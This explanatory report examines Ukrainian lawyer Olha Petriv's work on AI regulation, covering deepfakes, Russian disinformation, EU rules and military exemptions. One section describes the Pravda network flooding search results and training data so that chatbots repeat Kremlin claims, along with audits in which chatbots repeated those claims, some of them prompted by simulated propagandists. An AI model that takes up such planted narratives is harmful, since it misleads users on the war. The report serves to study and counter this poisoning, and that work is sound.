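# Olha Petriv on governing AI in wartime Ukraine: deepfakes, disinformation and military exemptions

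## Who is Olha Petriv, and what AI rules does Ukraine have during the war?

Olha Petriv is a Ukrainian lawyer who works on the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) at the Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law (CEDEM), a civil society organisation in Kyiv that has specialised in media law since it was founded in 2006. She has contributed to several of the documents with which Ukraine has tried to govern AI during Russia's full-scale war. The Ukrainian documents are all advisory, and the country has no AI statute, though it has promised the European Union that it will adopt one.

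Petriv sits on the AI development committee under Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, which is in charge of AI policy, according to her CEDEM staff profile, *Olha Petriv*. She also represents CEDEM on the AI committee of the Council of Europe, the Strasbourg human rights organisation, which is separate from the EU. That committee drafted the AI Convention, a 2024 treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. She belongs to the group handling legal and ethical questions for Ukraine's national language model, and she founded an AI startup called Mahaon. CEDEM also says she contributed to official guidance on intellectual property, on AI in the media and for developers, and to the Roadmap that set out Ukraine's approach to regulating AI.

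Petriv advises the ministry whose policy she comments on. She also coordinates the Code of Conduct, a voluntary code for technology companies and one of that policy's main tools. She is therefore a good source on what the policy is for, but a weaker one on whether it works, since she would partly be judging her own work.

Her public record is thin:

- **Proposals to the drafters of the AI Convention, before its adoption in 2024.** These were her own, but the public descriptions are brief. CEDEM mentions amendments to strengthen legal protection throughout an AI system's life. The Council of Europe mentions transparency, accountability and oversight, informed by Ukraine's experience of hybrid threats.
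- **A talk at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in Norway, June 2025.** She spoke on a panel about equality and inclusion in AI, and her own remarks dealt with disinformation and the education of children. The account is a news item, the Council of Europe's *Ukrainian AI legal expert warns of growing disinformation threat*, from the organisation whose project supported her trip. It quotes her directly only once, for a few sentences.
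- **A policy paper, August 2025.** This is the fullest source, and she shares it with Olena Spesyvtseva, a copyright and media lawyer at CEDEM. Petriv and Spesyvtseva, in *International Approaches to AI Development and Principles of Responsibility for Use*, compare EU and American policy and end with ten recommendations for Ukraine. Nothing in the text separates her passages from her co-author's.

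Petriv has also made a few shorter remarks. CEDEM publishes some of its work on AI without naming an author, and journalists sometimes quote it without naming a person. For example, CEDEM explains the national approach in Ukrainska Pravda's 2025 article *Ethical implementation of AI*, which does not mention Petriv. Searches in Ukrainian and English found no column signed by her alone, no full interview, and nothing from 2026. Her known views therefore all predate Ukraine's move from voluntary rules to a binding law, which began that year.

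### The two European models

The AI Act is the EU's regulation on AI. It has been in force since 1 August 2024 and sets duties according to the risk a system poses. Petriv and Spesyvtseva describe four levels of risk. The Act bans practices at the highest level, such as social scoring of citizens and techniques that manipulate people without their awareness. The second level is high-risk systems, for which Komersant Ukrainian's *Ethics and responsibility* (2025) gives the examples of facial recognition and AI used in education and employment. Their providers must manage risk and quality and register the systems, and the company that puts a system on the market is responsible for it even if someone else designed it. With limited-risk systems, people must be told that they are dealing with a machine, or that AI made the video they are watching. All other systems count as minimal risk. The Act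 does not apply to military, defence and national security uses.

Unlike the Act, which regulates products and the companies behind them, the AI Convention requires states to ensure that someone is accountable when an AI system harms human rights, democracy or the rule of law at any point in its life. States choose how to do this. Petriv and Spesyvtseva explain that they may use courts, administrative procedures, or civil and criminal liability, and that people need a way to challenge public-sector decisions. The Convention has no risk classes like the Act's. Its companion, HUDERIA, is a non-binding method for assessing how a system affects rights, and governments and companies may adapt it as they like.

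Each signatory decides how far the treaty applies to private business. According to the declarations in the Dutch government's treaty database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway undertook to apply the treaty's principles and obligations directly to private actors. Ukraine promised only to take "other appropriate measures", which leaves it free to rely on guidance and encouragement. When the ministry announced the signing, it said the principles would apply to companies indirectly, through state initiatives such as HUDERIA, Ukrainian News Agency's *Ukraine joins Council of Europe convention on AI* (2025) reported. A second Ukrainian declaration suspends the treaty in Russian-occupied territory until Ukraine regains its borders and restores constitutional order there.

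Ukraine signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on 15 May 2025 but has not ratified it. The Dutch record still showed no ratification in late October 2026, and the government's change log, *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*, had no Ukrainian entry after the signature. Of the 21 signatories, only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026. According to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them by Council of Europe members, so Ukraine's ratification alone would not be enough.

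This weakens one step in the 2025 paper, where Petriv and Spesyvtseva write that Ukraine must develop a regulatory framework because it joined the Convention. Signing a treaty signals intent and obliges a state not to undermine it, but the state must build accountability mechanisms only once it has ratified the treaty and the treaty has entered into force. Ukraine faces stronger pressure from the EU.

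### Why a candidate follows rules that do not yet bind it

In August 2025 Petriv and Spesyvtseva could still call alignment with the AI Act "voluntary and initiative approximation". They recommended it mainly because Ukraine's association agreement with the EU already points toward alignment, and because the Act will apply automatically on the day Ukraine becomes a member. If Ukraine waited until then, it would have to find regulators, trained staff and compliant companies all at once.

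Ukraine's approach to AI rules has since become less voluntary. In March 2026 the European Commission gave Ukraine its conditions for accession, which include harmonising its AI legislation with European standards, according to SUD.UA's *Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine Will Have Its Own Legal Framework* (2026). On 30 June, Taras Kachka, the deputy prime minister for European integration, explained the requirements to parliament's digital transformation committee. He described two benchmarks for the digital chapter, according to the transcript, the Verkhovna Rada's *Стенограма засідання Комітету Верховної Ради України з питань цифрової трансформації* (2026). One covers legislation, including AI legislation, and the other requires Ukraine to show that it has the administrative capacity to enforce its laws. He compared the process to a game in which a player must collect achievements, preferably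 all of them, to reach the next level.

Kira Rudyk, a member of the committee, said many European countries now think the Act overregulates, and asked whether the Commission would really insist that Ukraine copy it. Kachka granted that Ukraine's digital successes owed something to light regulation, and called the mismatch with EU rules more a problem for Ukraine than for the EU. But he advised against waiting for Brussels to relent, because he suspected that the revisions under way would replace one set of rules with another. He suggested a Ukrainian model that is compatible with the EU's and built on the principles behind the Act, such as data protection and fundamental rights, which he expected to outlast its present wording. That leaves Ukraine some room to design its own rules, but nobody has said how much.

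The ministry also made a commercial argument two years earlier in its White Paper on AI regulation, *Біла книга з регулювання ШІ в Україні*, prepared by Hordii Rumiantsev (2024). Companies that sell in many markets tend to build to the strictest standard among them, and EU firms will hesitate to work with a Ukrainian partner whose product could bring sanctions on both. The White Paper cites a survey in which 125 of 219 AI companies had their head office abroad. This supports the argument only loosely, since a foreign head office may be outside the EU.

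### From the 2020 Concept to a first bill

Ukraine's AI policy predates the full-scale invasion. In December 2020 the Cabinet of Ministers approved a Concept of Artificial Intelligence Development, which listed missing or imperfect legal regulation among the country's problems, along with low investment and poor digital literacy. Its principles were advisory and covered respect for rights, data protection, transparency and the responsibility of those who build and use AI.

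Ukraine's current approach to AI regulation dates from October 2023, when the ministry and its expert committee on AI presented the Roadmap. The Roadmap introduced what Ukrainian officials call the bottom-up approach, in which guidance and voluntary commitments come first and a binding law comes later. According to Ukrainian Law Firms (2024), one of its principles was to learn from other countries' experience and avoid being among the first to regulate.

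The White Paper of June 2024 turned this into a two-stage plan. For the first two to three years, the state would introduce no new binding rules. It would help companies prepare by offering a method for assessing a product's impact on human rights, voluntary labelling, codes of conduct, sector guidelines, and a regulatory sandbox, where companies test new systems under supervision before selling them. The second stage would be a law modelled on the AI Act, with some of its duties possibly delayed further. The plan excluded defence from the start.

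Rumiantsev gives several reasons for the delay, and the one most specific to wartime is a lack of money. A law on AI needs a regulator who can stop a violation as it happens. Britain planned to spend £10 million just to strengthen its existing regulators, and Ukraine could not find even a proportionate sum during the war. Qualified staff were also scarce. Lawmakers had little experience to draw on, because data protection law had developed over decades, beginning with paper card indexes, while work on AI law was starting almost from zero. The public was not pressing hard either way. In a Kantar poll that the White Paper cites, 45% wanted a law on AI, 14% opposed one and 41% could not decide.

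Rumiantsev argues that a regulator is indispensable because a ban backed only by the courts works badly online, where the same violation recurs while the victim waits for a judgment. If he is right, people harmed by AI during the preparatory stage have only the kind of remedy he considers inadequate. The White Paper is fairly open about this trade-off. It describes rights and innovation as two ends of a scale, says that Ukraine is choosing a point on it, and does not claim that both can be fully protected.

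The voluntary tools followed over the next two years, including the Code of Conduct in December 2024, and Ukraine signed the AI Convention in May 2025. In April 2026 the government approved a national programme for adapting Ukrainian law to EU law. The programme calls for a separate law on AI, and a working group to draft it first met in June. The group operates under parliament's digital transformation committee and has more than 100 participants, including members of parliament, officials, civil society organisations and foreign experts.

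In a statement carried by dev.ua's *In 2026, the Ministry of Digital Affairs plans to develop a law* (2026), the ministry said Ukraine was completing the stage of preparation and self-regulation, was ready for clear legislative rules, and would draft the law during 2026. By September the emphasis had shifted back to preparation. Roman Kyslyi, the chief AI officer at the ministry's centre of excellence, told the technology industry that the state would first help companies adapt to the AI Act "and only then do we adopt legislation", as quoted in the IT Ukraine Association's *Development of the AI Ecosystem and Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026). The two statements are compatible, since drafting can continue while companies prepare. But Kachka gave the committee a target of December 2028 for the AI law, or sooner if possible. By that date, four and a half years would have passed, instead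 of the two to three promised in 2024. Another committee member, V. V. Podhorna, objected that a law finished in 2028 would already be out of date, and proposed that Ukraine change its rules in step with the EU's own amendments.

Ukraine has also not yet chosen an AI regulator. At the June hearing, one speaker described a plan to turn the existing communications regulator into a single digital regulator and said the government would consider adding AI to its tasks.

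### What is law now, and what only looks like it

No official draft of the AI law had appeared by September 2026. The law firm CMS, in its guide *AI laws and regulation in Ukraine*, expected a bill in the last quarter of the year. An AI strategy to 2030 was also unfinished in June. The ministry's text, *Стратегія розвитку штучного інтелекту в Україні на період до 2030 року*, still had blanks for the date and number of the government's approval. A national strategy was the first of the ten recommendations in the 2025 paper.

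Two documents that turn up in searches can be mistaken for official Ukrainian laws or bills. *Проєкт Закону України «Про штучний інтелект»* (2026), a full-length bill, appeared on a legal website in May 2026, before the working group had met. It covers both AI systems and general-purpose models, much as the AI Act does, but it seems to be a private draft, and nothing marks it as a registered bill. *Law of Ukraine on Regulating Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024), an English text on a Tel Aviv University site, sets out rules on deepfakes, meaning images, recordings and videos made or altered with AI that falsely appear authentic. It has numbered articles and reads like a statute, but no official Ukrainian source confirms it, and CMS states that Ukraine has no dedicated AI law in force.

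Older, more general laws do apply. CMS lists those on personal data (2010), cybersecurity (2017), cloud services (2022), copyright (2022) and information (1992). The copyright law comes closest to addressing AI by name, because it covers non-original objects that computer programs generate. Supervision is also split among several bodies. The parliamentary human rights commissioner oversees personal data, the state communications security service handles cybersecurity, and the Ministry of Digital Transformation writes AI policy and non-binding recommendations.

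## How does she propose to counter deepfakes and AI disinformation?

Petriv's main answer is education, especially of children. She has set this out in her own name only once, in her June 2025 talk at the Internet Governance Forum. The legal remedies associated with her are a rule for election campaigns, which she and Spesyvtseva proposed in their 2025 paper, and a broader list of recommendations, which CEDEM published in 2024 without naming an author.

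There are two accounts of the talk. The session's captions, which the forum published as *AI and Disinformation* (2025), are garbled in many places, including in her remarks. The Council of Europe's news item is readable, but it places her on a panel about equality and inclusion, whereas the captions show a forum on disinformation organised by the Council of Europe. Her main remarks end with almost the same line in both accounts, so they very probably describe the same talk.

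### Teaching children with an AI companion

According to the captions, Petriv told the session that Ukrainians deal with disinformation every day. She said that children, who use AI a great deal, spread false material and are sometimes its victims, when someone uses their faces to make it. She added that deepfakes were spreading in schools as well as in politics.

She wanted children to learn how AI works and practise critical thinking with an AI companion, rather than be kept away from AI. She thought they would find a companion easier to follow than lectures or moral lessons. According to the Council of Europe, she called company self-regulation "a crucial step" against disinformation but said it would not be enough. She warned that unless adults teach children how to think, "someone else will teach them what to think".

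David Caswell, a consultant on AI in journalism who sat on the same panel, called the companion a brilliant idea, and the moderator singled it out again at the end. The captions don't include its name or any trial results. It is still unknown whether children who use such a companion get better at recognising fakes.

### A real girl with a false voice

Petriv said someone had used a Ukrainian girl's name and face to spread a story that she disliked American schools, which distressed Ukrainian refugees abroad. The captions contain little more detail, but the description fits a case investigated by Voice of America (VOA), the US government's international broadcaster, in *Russian deepfake videos target Ukrainian refugees, including teen*. The video looks like a television report about a teenage refugee at a private school in the United States. It opens with genuine footage of her, then cuts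 to crowded corridors and packets of crack cocaine. A voice that sounds like hers calls public schools dangerous, repeats racist stereotypes and says Americans should pay for her safety. VOA concluded that the makers had probably copied her voice with AI, and withheld her identity.

Ukrainian fact-checkers traced the video's footage in Gwara Media's *No, student from Ukraine didn't complain about dangers of "drugs, shooting"* (2025). The opening came from a VOA report of 20 December 2024, and the later footage from a CBS New York item about hateful graffiti and a PBS report from 2011. Pro-Russian Telegram channels were sharing the video by 6 January 2025.

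So probably only the voice was synthetic. Anyone who examined the girl's face for signs of forgery would have found none.

VOA linked the video to Matryoshka, a Russian operation that imitates Western news outlets. A post on X with the fake refugee videos drew more than 55,000 views, a number that Olga Tokariuk of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, considered no longer marginal. Antibot4Navalny, a group that tracks Russian operations, thought that the operation's own accounts had done most of the sharing and that very few real people had seen it. The video harms the girl even if few people saw it, but it is much less certain to have turned anyone against refugees.

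### Disclosure rules and who has to obey them

CEDEM described two deepfakes of Ukrainian officials in *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* (2024). In one, an impostor used a deepfake of Dmytro Kuleba, the former foreign minister, to talk to Benjamin Cardin, who chaired the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee. The impostor brought up the coming elections, and Cardin noticed the deception and ended the call. In the other, the Russian side circulated a deepfake of Oleksiy Danilov, a former secretary of Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council, seeming to comment on a terrorist attack in Russia.

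CEDEM recommends that the state pass laws against deepfakes made to manipulate people, run awareness campaigns, and develop labelling standards with technology companies. It asks civil society to teach media literacy and critical thinking, and to monitor and debunk fakes.

Petriv and Spesyvtseva also propose a narrower measure, amending Ukraine's Electoral Code to require political campaigns to disclose any use of AI or deepfakes. They cite Texas and Virginia as precedents, but these are weak because the laws they describe from those states elsewhere in the paper deal with child abuse images, fraud and sexual images. CEDEM's earlier analysis has better examples, both from 2019: a Texas law against deepfakes intended to influence elections, and a California law against fabricated recordings of candidates within 60 days of a vote, unless the recording carries a clear disclosure. Martial law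 ruled out elections in Ukraine when the 2025 paper appeared, so the rule could only apply to a later campaign.

A Ukrainian party would have reason to obey such a rule because, unlike the people who replaced the schoolgirl's voice, it has a name, candidates and something to lose. The proposal would therefore help against domestic dirty tricks but do little against Russian disinformation, a difference Petriv and Spesyvtseva do not discuss.

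The AI Act's labelling duties have the same limit. From 2 August 2026, people must clearly label deepfakes, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The code, which explains how to comply, is voluntary, but national authorities across the EU can enforce the duties (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). The disclosure duty falls on "deployers", meaning those who use an AI system, and not on platforms as such, according to Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy*. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* adds that deepfakes made before August need no label.

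Companies that provide the generators have a separate duty to mark their output in a form that software can read. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). These marks could be more useful against Russia than visible labels, because a platform might detect one even when the person posting the video lies about its origin. But that would only work if the people behind the video used a generator whose maker complies, the mark survived editing, and the platform looked for it. Irena Guidikova, who moderated the 2025 session for the Council of Europe, said platforms had recently been backing away from fact-checking.

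Labels can also disappear when no hostile state is involved. According to CEDEM, the account that originally posted a fake video of Kamala Harris marked it as parody, but Elon Musk reposted it without the disclaimer.

One proposal in the 2025 paper that does not depend on anyone's honesty is a public computing resource for Ukrainian researchers, with grants of processor time for teams working on threat detection and countering disinformation, among other things. Petriv and Spesyvtseva suggest running it on state cloud infrastructure with private partners, but do not say how a team that detected a fake would get a platform to act on it. This seems the part most in need of detail, since Ukraine's main adversary will not label anything.

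### What the Russian operations do

A deepfake rule would miss much of what Russia spreads, because it relies more on invented stories than on deepfakes. The most productive operation, Storm-1516, plants false stories on bogus news sites, supports them with forged documents or AI-made personas, and spreads them through anonymous accounts and sympathetic influencers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, had debunked 400 false Russian claims about the war by December 2025. Maitland and Lee (2025) reported in *400 and Counting* that Storm-1516 produced 24 of that year's claims, compared with 15 from the state outlets RT and Sputnik combined.

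Huet, Wolf and Maitland (2026), in *Russian Influence Campaign Shifts to Target Ukraine's European Allies Funding its Defense*, counted 34 Storm-1516 claims about France and Germany between January 2025 and late February 2026, with 274 million views on X alone. Another 25 claims in 2025 were directly about Ukraine. Since July 2025, Storm-1516 has repeatedly copied the names and logos of real news outlets, and it has put real journalists' names on its articles. Matryoshka published 57 videos about France and Germany in the first two months of 2026, more than the 45 it made in all of 2025, though its videos usually spread much less than Storm-1516's claims.

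Western governments quickly sanctioned RT and Sputnik after the invasion. Sophie Williams-Dunning, a researcher at the think tank RUSI, told the BBC that covert campaigns are harder to answer because Russia can deny them (RUSI, *The AI videos supercharging Russia's online disinformation campaigns*, 2026). Governments can still sanction named individuals. In December 2025, the EU sanctioned John Mark Dougan, an American in Russia whose work NewsGuard counts as part of Storm-1516. He denies any link to the Russian government.

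Other counts are consistent with this, though they measure different things. The Odessa Journal reports that Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation identified 191 Russian operations from the start of 2025, with at least 84.5 million views. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes more than two dozen channels that mix invented events into what looks like ordinary news. One of them falsely reported in January that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv. The two billion views include views of accurate videos, and none of these totals measures how many people believed the false claims.

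Russian sources increasingly use AI-made or AI-altered videos to claim Ukrainian territory that Russian forces have not taken. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026) attributes this largely to a grassroots effort by pro-war bloggers, so some of the newest material may not come from the state.

### Whether a chatbot can teach this

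Education, if it works, has a clear advantage over labelling because it doesn't need Russia's cooperation. But Petriv's companion would be an AI system, and another speaker at the session, NewsGuard's Chine Labbé, had just explained how often chatbots repeat false claims. Nobody connects the two points in the session's captions.

In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) studied the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Kremlin propaganda and have almost no human readers. One English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month, yet the network published some 3.6 million articles in 2024. The network's apparent purpose is to fill search results and training data with its stories so that chatbots pick them up.

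NewsGuard took 15 false claims from the network and put each to 10 chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce disinformation. Of the 450 responses, 34% repeated the claim, 18% gave no real answer and 48% debunked it. A third of the prompts were deliberate attempts at misuse, so the result is a poor guide to what a curious child would see.

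Researchers who repeated part of the test for *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) found a far lower rate. In April 2025, working from Manchester and Bern, they put 13 prompts, five of them NewsGuard's, to four chatbots, and 21 of the 416 responses (5%) supported a false claim. The chatbots linked to Pravda sites almost only when asked narrow questions on subjects that reliable outlets had not covered, so the researchers blame gaps in good information more than Russian manipulation. They also say NewsGuard published neither its full prompts nor its coding scheme, and grouped claims that chatbots repeated with claims they flagged.

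The chatbots may also have improved in the meantime. In NewsGuard's May audit, *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), they failed to counter Pravda claims 24% of the time, down from 52% in March. Both figures count non-answers as failures.

The results of NewsGuard's general audits, which cover all kinds of news, vary too much to show a trend. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that the rate of false information rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. But the share of answers that either repeated a false claim or gave no real answer fell from 40% in June 2025, the month Petriv spoke, to 25% in July, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). Each audit uses only about ten claims, so a few hard ones can change the result a lot. Part of the rise over the year probably came from companies letting chatbots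 search the web and answer questions they used to decline, as Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains. The last audit with a public rate, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), put it above 28% in January 2026.

The most recent test is more encouraging and closer to ordinary use. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions in July about Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. None of the prompts were the kind a would-be propagandist would write. The chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the falsehoods and failed less often than ordinary search results. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled, every chatbot corrected the false premise. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots.

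All of those questions were in English. A seven-language audit by Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), *AI Misinformation Monitor*, found failure rates above 50% in Russian, again counting non-answers as failures. A companion for Ukrainian children would need testing in the languages they use, and it would be safer if it drew on a checked set of sources rather than the open web.

These studies also strengthen CEDEM's case for debunking. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that fact-checks can greatly improve a chatbot's answers once they enter its training data. An article like Gwara Media's may therefore improve chatbots' answers even if few people read it.

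### Can education keep up, and does it cost trust?

An audience member who had taught digital privacy and AI literacy told the 2025 session that education was a very hard battle to win because of the scale of the problem. They asked how to give AI companies an incentive to keep to the truth. Guidikova asked Petriv a similar question about motivating companies. A Finnish participant asked at what age children should learn about AI.

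Petriv said that children need a safe environment, that companies whose services children use should act ethically, and that parents and teachers need help too. She thought children should learn at school how algorithms work. On age, she said only that children already use AI when they are very young. She added that AI can help them ask more questions, and pointed to Estonia's AI Leap programme for schools.

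This does not answer the point about scale. The Pravda network alone published an estimated 20,000 articles every 48 hours, too many for any school to discuss one by one. Petriv could have replied that a child who has learned to look for the original source can use that habit on any number of fakes. That is a reasonable hope, but it depends on the habit lasting outside the classroom, and she cited no evidence that it does. She also did not say what would make a reluctant company behave ethically.

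Before Petriv spoke, Maria Nordström, who works on AI policy at Sweden's finance ministry, had asked what happens to democracy when people question all information. She supports AI literacy, but said a key challenge is warning people without further eroding their trust. The captions show no reply from Petriv.

Some research supports Nordström's worry. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* cites studies in which alarm about disinformation lowered trust in the media and made people more sceptical of credible reports. It recommends teaching verification alongside criticism. In the case of the schoolgirl video, a child who has learned only to be suspicious might dismiss the genuine VOA report along with the fake, whereas Gwara Media's fact-checkers identified the school from the emblem on the girl's uniform and found the original broadcast. Petriv's proposal could include lessons in verification, but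 the surviving accounts mention questioning content and not how to check it.

### Laws against falsehood

In its 2024 analysis, CEDEM warns about the risks of stricter laws, citing Singapore as an example. Singapore's 2019 act on online falsehoods lets the government demand that people remove or correct content it considers false, which can include deepfakes. CEDEM acknowledges that this allows a quick response, but notes that Human Rights Watch and others say the law suppresses free speech. It says such measures must not be used against legitimate criticism.

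The Electoral Code proposal mostly avoids this danger, because an official would have to establish whether a campaign had used AI, not whether its message was true. CEDEM's own call for laws against deepfakes made "for manipulative purposes" is riskier, because somebody has to judge the purpose, and a government at war may be quick to treat criticism of how it is fighting as manipulation. CEDEM does not say who should decide or how a speaker could appeal, and Petriv has not addressed the question in her own statements.

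## Should military AI stay outside civilian AI rules?

Petriv has no known position on whether military AI should stay outside civilian law. The 2025 paper describes the AI Act's exclusion of military and national security uses without arguing for or against it. Petriv and Spesyvtseva ask for safeguards on AI in national security, but they leave it unclear whether these should cover weapons. The question matters because Ukraine uses AI in the war and also plans to turn its wartime systems into civilian products.

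### What the EU and the Council of Europe leave out

Article 2(3) exempts a system from the AI Act in so far as someone, whether an army or a private contractor, sells, deploys or uses it "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. Because the exemption depends on purpose, image-recognition software that is exempt when it guides a drone to a tank is covered by the Act when police use it to look for a suspect.

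Recital 24, in the Act's explanatory preamble, deals with mixed uses. If police use a military system, even temporarily, the Act applies and they must make sure the system complies. A company that sells one product to both armies and police must comply from the start. The Act does not cover an army's own use of such a product, or its use of a civilian one. A recital is not binding on its own, but these results fit the word "exclusively" in the article.

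The EU's reasons are largely about who should make the rules. According to the recital, international law is the better framework for regulating lethal force. The EU treaties also leave national security to each member state, so each can regulate its own military AI as strictly as it likes.

The 2025 paper's summary is close to the recital but omits some of its details. Petriv and Spesyvtseva write that a military system falls under the Act if someone "simultaneously" uses it for civilian, humanitarian or policing purposes. This is too narrow, since later or temporary use is enough. They also leave out the word "exclusively", and they say that the organisation using the system must comply without mentioning that a company selling it for both military and non-military purposes must comply too. A Ukrainian drone maker hoping for civilian customers in the EU would need to know about the seller's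 duty.

Article 3 of the AI Convention treats national defence and national security differently, while the AI Act groups them together. National defence is outside the treaty, as Komersant's *Security and transparency* also notes. For national security, a state need not apply the treaty, but it must still comply with international law, including its human rights obligations. Kovalenko and Voinov (2024) drew the same distinction from the treaty's final draft in *Штучний інтелект та права людини*, a study for the Ukrainian Helsinki Human Rights Union. A state that calls a surveillance system a matter of national security therefore avoids the AI Convention's duties on AI, but is still bound by the European Convention on Human Rights.

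### What "a human makes the final decision" would cover

The fifth of the 2025 paper's ten recommendations is to adopt binding rules requiring a human to make the final decision, and to prohibit full autonomy in "critical scenarios". Agencies would also test security systems in simulation, log the AI's decisions and have outside experts help assess the risks of new systems.

Petriv and Spesyvtseva never define a critical scenario. Their examples are automated threat detection, identity checks at the border and analysis of cyber risks. They list cyber defence, information threats, critical infrastructure and border control as parts of national security. None of these is a weapon. But they open the paper by asking how to keep AI reliable in armed conflict and who will answer for its decisions, and it is hard to think of a more critical scenario than a drone strike. A narrow reading that excludes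 weapons fits the text better, but they don't rule out a wider one that includes them.

The wide reading could restrict weapons that Ukraine already uses. ZN.UA's *The Shield Must Be Cheaper Than the Sword* (2026) describes drones that pick out the target themselves over the last few hundred metres, where jamming would cut off an operator. Kovalenko and Voinov describe loitering munitions that take over only once the operator has helped find and confirm the target. Those munitions would comply if confirming the target counts as the final decision, but a jammed drone could not comply if an operator must be able to call off the strike until impact.

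Kovalenko and Voinov doubt that a complete ban on autonomous weapons would succeed, but they want operators to keep active control over final decisions and advise against letting AI use force on its own. They also argue that commanders remain responsible for an unlawful attack even if the weapon was working without supervision.

Human control can also mean rather little in practice, judging by the 2025 paper's account of the Pentagon. Petriv and Spesyvtseva write that the Pentagon formally keeps a human in the loop, but only where this does not conflict with operational or combat needs. They add that a system may act with partial or full autonomy in clearly defined and technically controlled situations. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, reissued in 2023, sets a looser formal requirement. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not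 mean a person approving each strike.

Petriv and Spesyvtseva are more critical of the Pentagon's secrecy. Its AI Rapid Capabilities Cell had $100 million for 2024 and 2025 to bring generative AI into work such as intelligence analysis, planning and command support. The department does not disclose most of its models' characteristics, test methods or audit results. They accept that this protects an operational advantage and speeds up adoption, but say the lack of independent audit undermines trust in decisions that can affect human rights and international stability. Their own proposal has a similar gap, because they don't say who outside the security services could read the logs they want Ukraine to keep.

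### Facial recognition from the battlefield to the border

A facial recognition tool can move quickly between these categories. Clearview AI, an American company, compares a photograph with a database of more than 30 billion images, about 2 billion of them from the Russian social network VKontakte. It offered its service to Ukraine at the start of the full-scale invasion. Kovalenko and Voinov report that by 2024 about 18 Ukrainian agencies were using it, including the National Police and the border guard. The AI Act does not bind these agencies, so the discussion below describes how it would apply to them if Ukraine were already an EU member.

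Suppose first that a military unit photographs a dead Russian soldier and uses Clearview's software to search for his name. If the purpose is purely military, the AI Act does not apply, even if Clearview also sells the software to police. But Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, said the country used Clearview to identify bodies and inform the soldiers' families. That sounds at least partly humanitarian, and the Act applies to systems used for humanitarian purposes. An army lawyer could reply that the search is a military task because the laws of war require armies to account for the enemy's dead.

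Ukraine currently has no AI law for the unit to follow. The 2010 law on personal data normally requires consent or another legal ground for processing data. Article 25 allows other laws to restrict the main processing rules and people's rights over their data, as far as necessary in a democratic society for national security or certain other aims. International humanitarian law also applies.

Now suppose the police run the same search on a video of a suspected collaborator. This is law enforcement, so the AI Act would apply. The Act bans AI systems that build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet, which is how Clearview built its own, so Ukrainian police would probably need another product. Searching recorded footage with that product would still count as high-risk. To look for a known suspect, police would have to request authorisation from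 a court or similar authority within 48 hours at the latest. They would not need authorisation for a first identification based on facts directly linked to the crime. The Act also bans police from scanning faces live in public places, except in narrow cases such as an imminent attack or the search for a missing person. The bans already apply in the EU, but the high-risk duties have been postponed.

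The 2025 paper is misleading here. Petriv and Spesyvtseva write that the Act prohibits processing personal data for biometric identification except for law enforcement. A reader could conclude that police are free to use biometric identification, but some of the Act's strictest limits apply to police.

Ukrainian police must follow the same 2010 data law as the army, with the same exception for national security. They must also respect the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires any intrusion on privacy to have a legal basis, a legitimate aim and proportionate means. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated a peaceful protester's rights by using facial recognition to find him. Kovalenko and Voinov discuss a 2022 bill, No. 8153, that would specify when authorities may process biometric data, but the 2010 law still applies.

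Finally, a border guard photographs a traveller at a checkpoint. Identifying people for border control is another high-risk use under the AI Act. If the guard is looking for a Russian saboteur, however, the state could call the search national security and place it outside the Act, even though the officer, camera and database may be the same. The exclusion covers only systems used "exclusively" for such purposes, so a system that serves both purposes cannot claim it for ordinary border checks. Still, governments have an obvious motive to define national security broadly.

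In Ukraine the guard's purpose currently matters less, because no AI law imposes extra duties on ordinary border checks. In their 2025 paper, Petriv and Spesyvtseva propose two changes: human control over border checks, and a ban in the personal data law on biometric identification without special permission. They do not say who would grant the permission or whether the army would need it too. Human control would help only if guards sometimes overrule the software, because a guard who accepts every match leaves the decision to the software.

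### Would rules handicap Ukraine against Russia?

The Ukrainian government's main argument for keeping defence outside civilian AI rules is that Russia would not follow the same rules. The ministry's 2024 White Paper states that restricting military AI through national law would therefore only put Ukraine at a disadvantage. It treats international humanitarian law as the only workable way to regulate military AI, preferably through a new or updated convention with effective compliance checks. *Regulation of artificial intelligence* (Kozhukhar and Petrenko, 2026), an article for the International Bar Association, reports the same reasoning as current policy but does not argue for it.

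The argument is strong when applied to weapons. If Ukraine required an operator to stay in contact with every drone, Russian jamming would immediately become more effective. The argument is weaker for a police search or an identity check far from the front, where the person at risk is usually a Ukrainian civilian. It is also stronger against bans than against requirements for testing and record-keeping, which take time but leave the weapon available.

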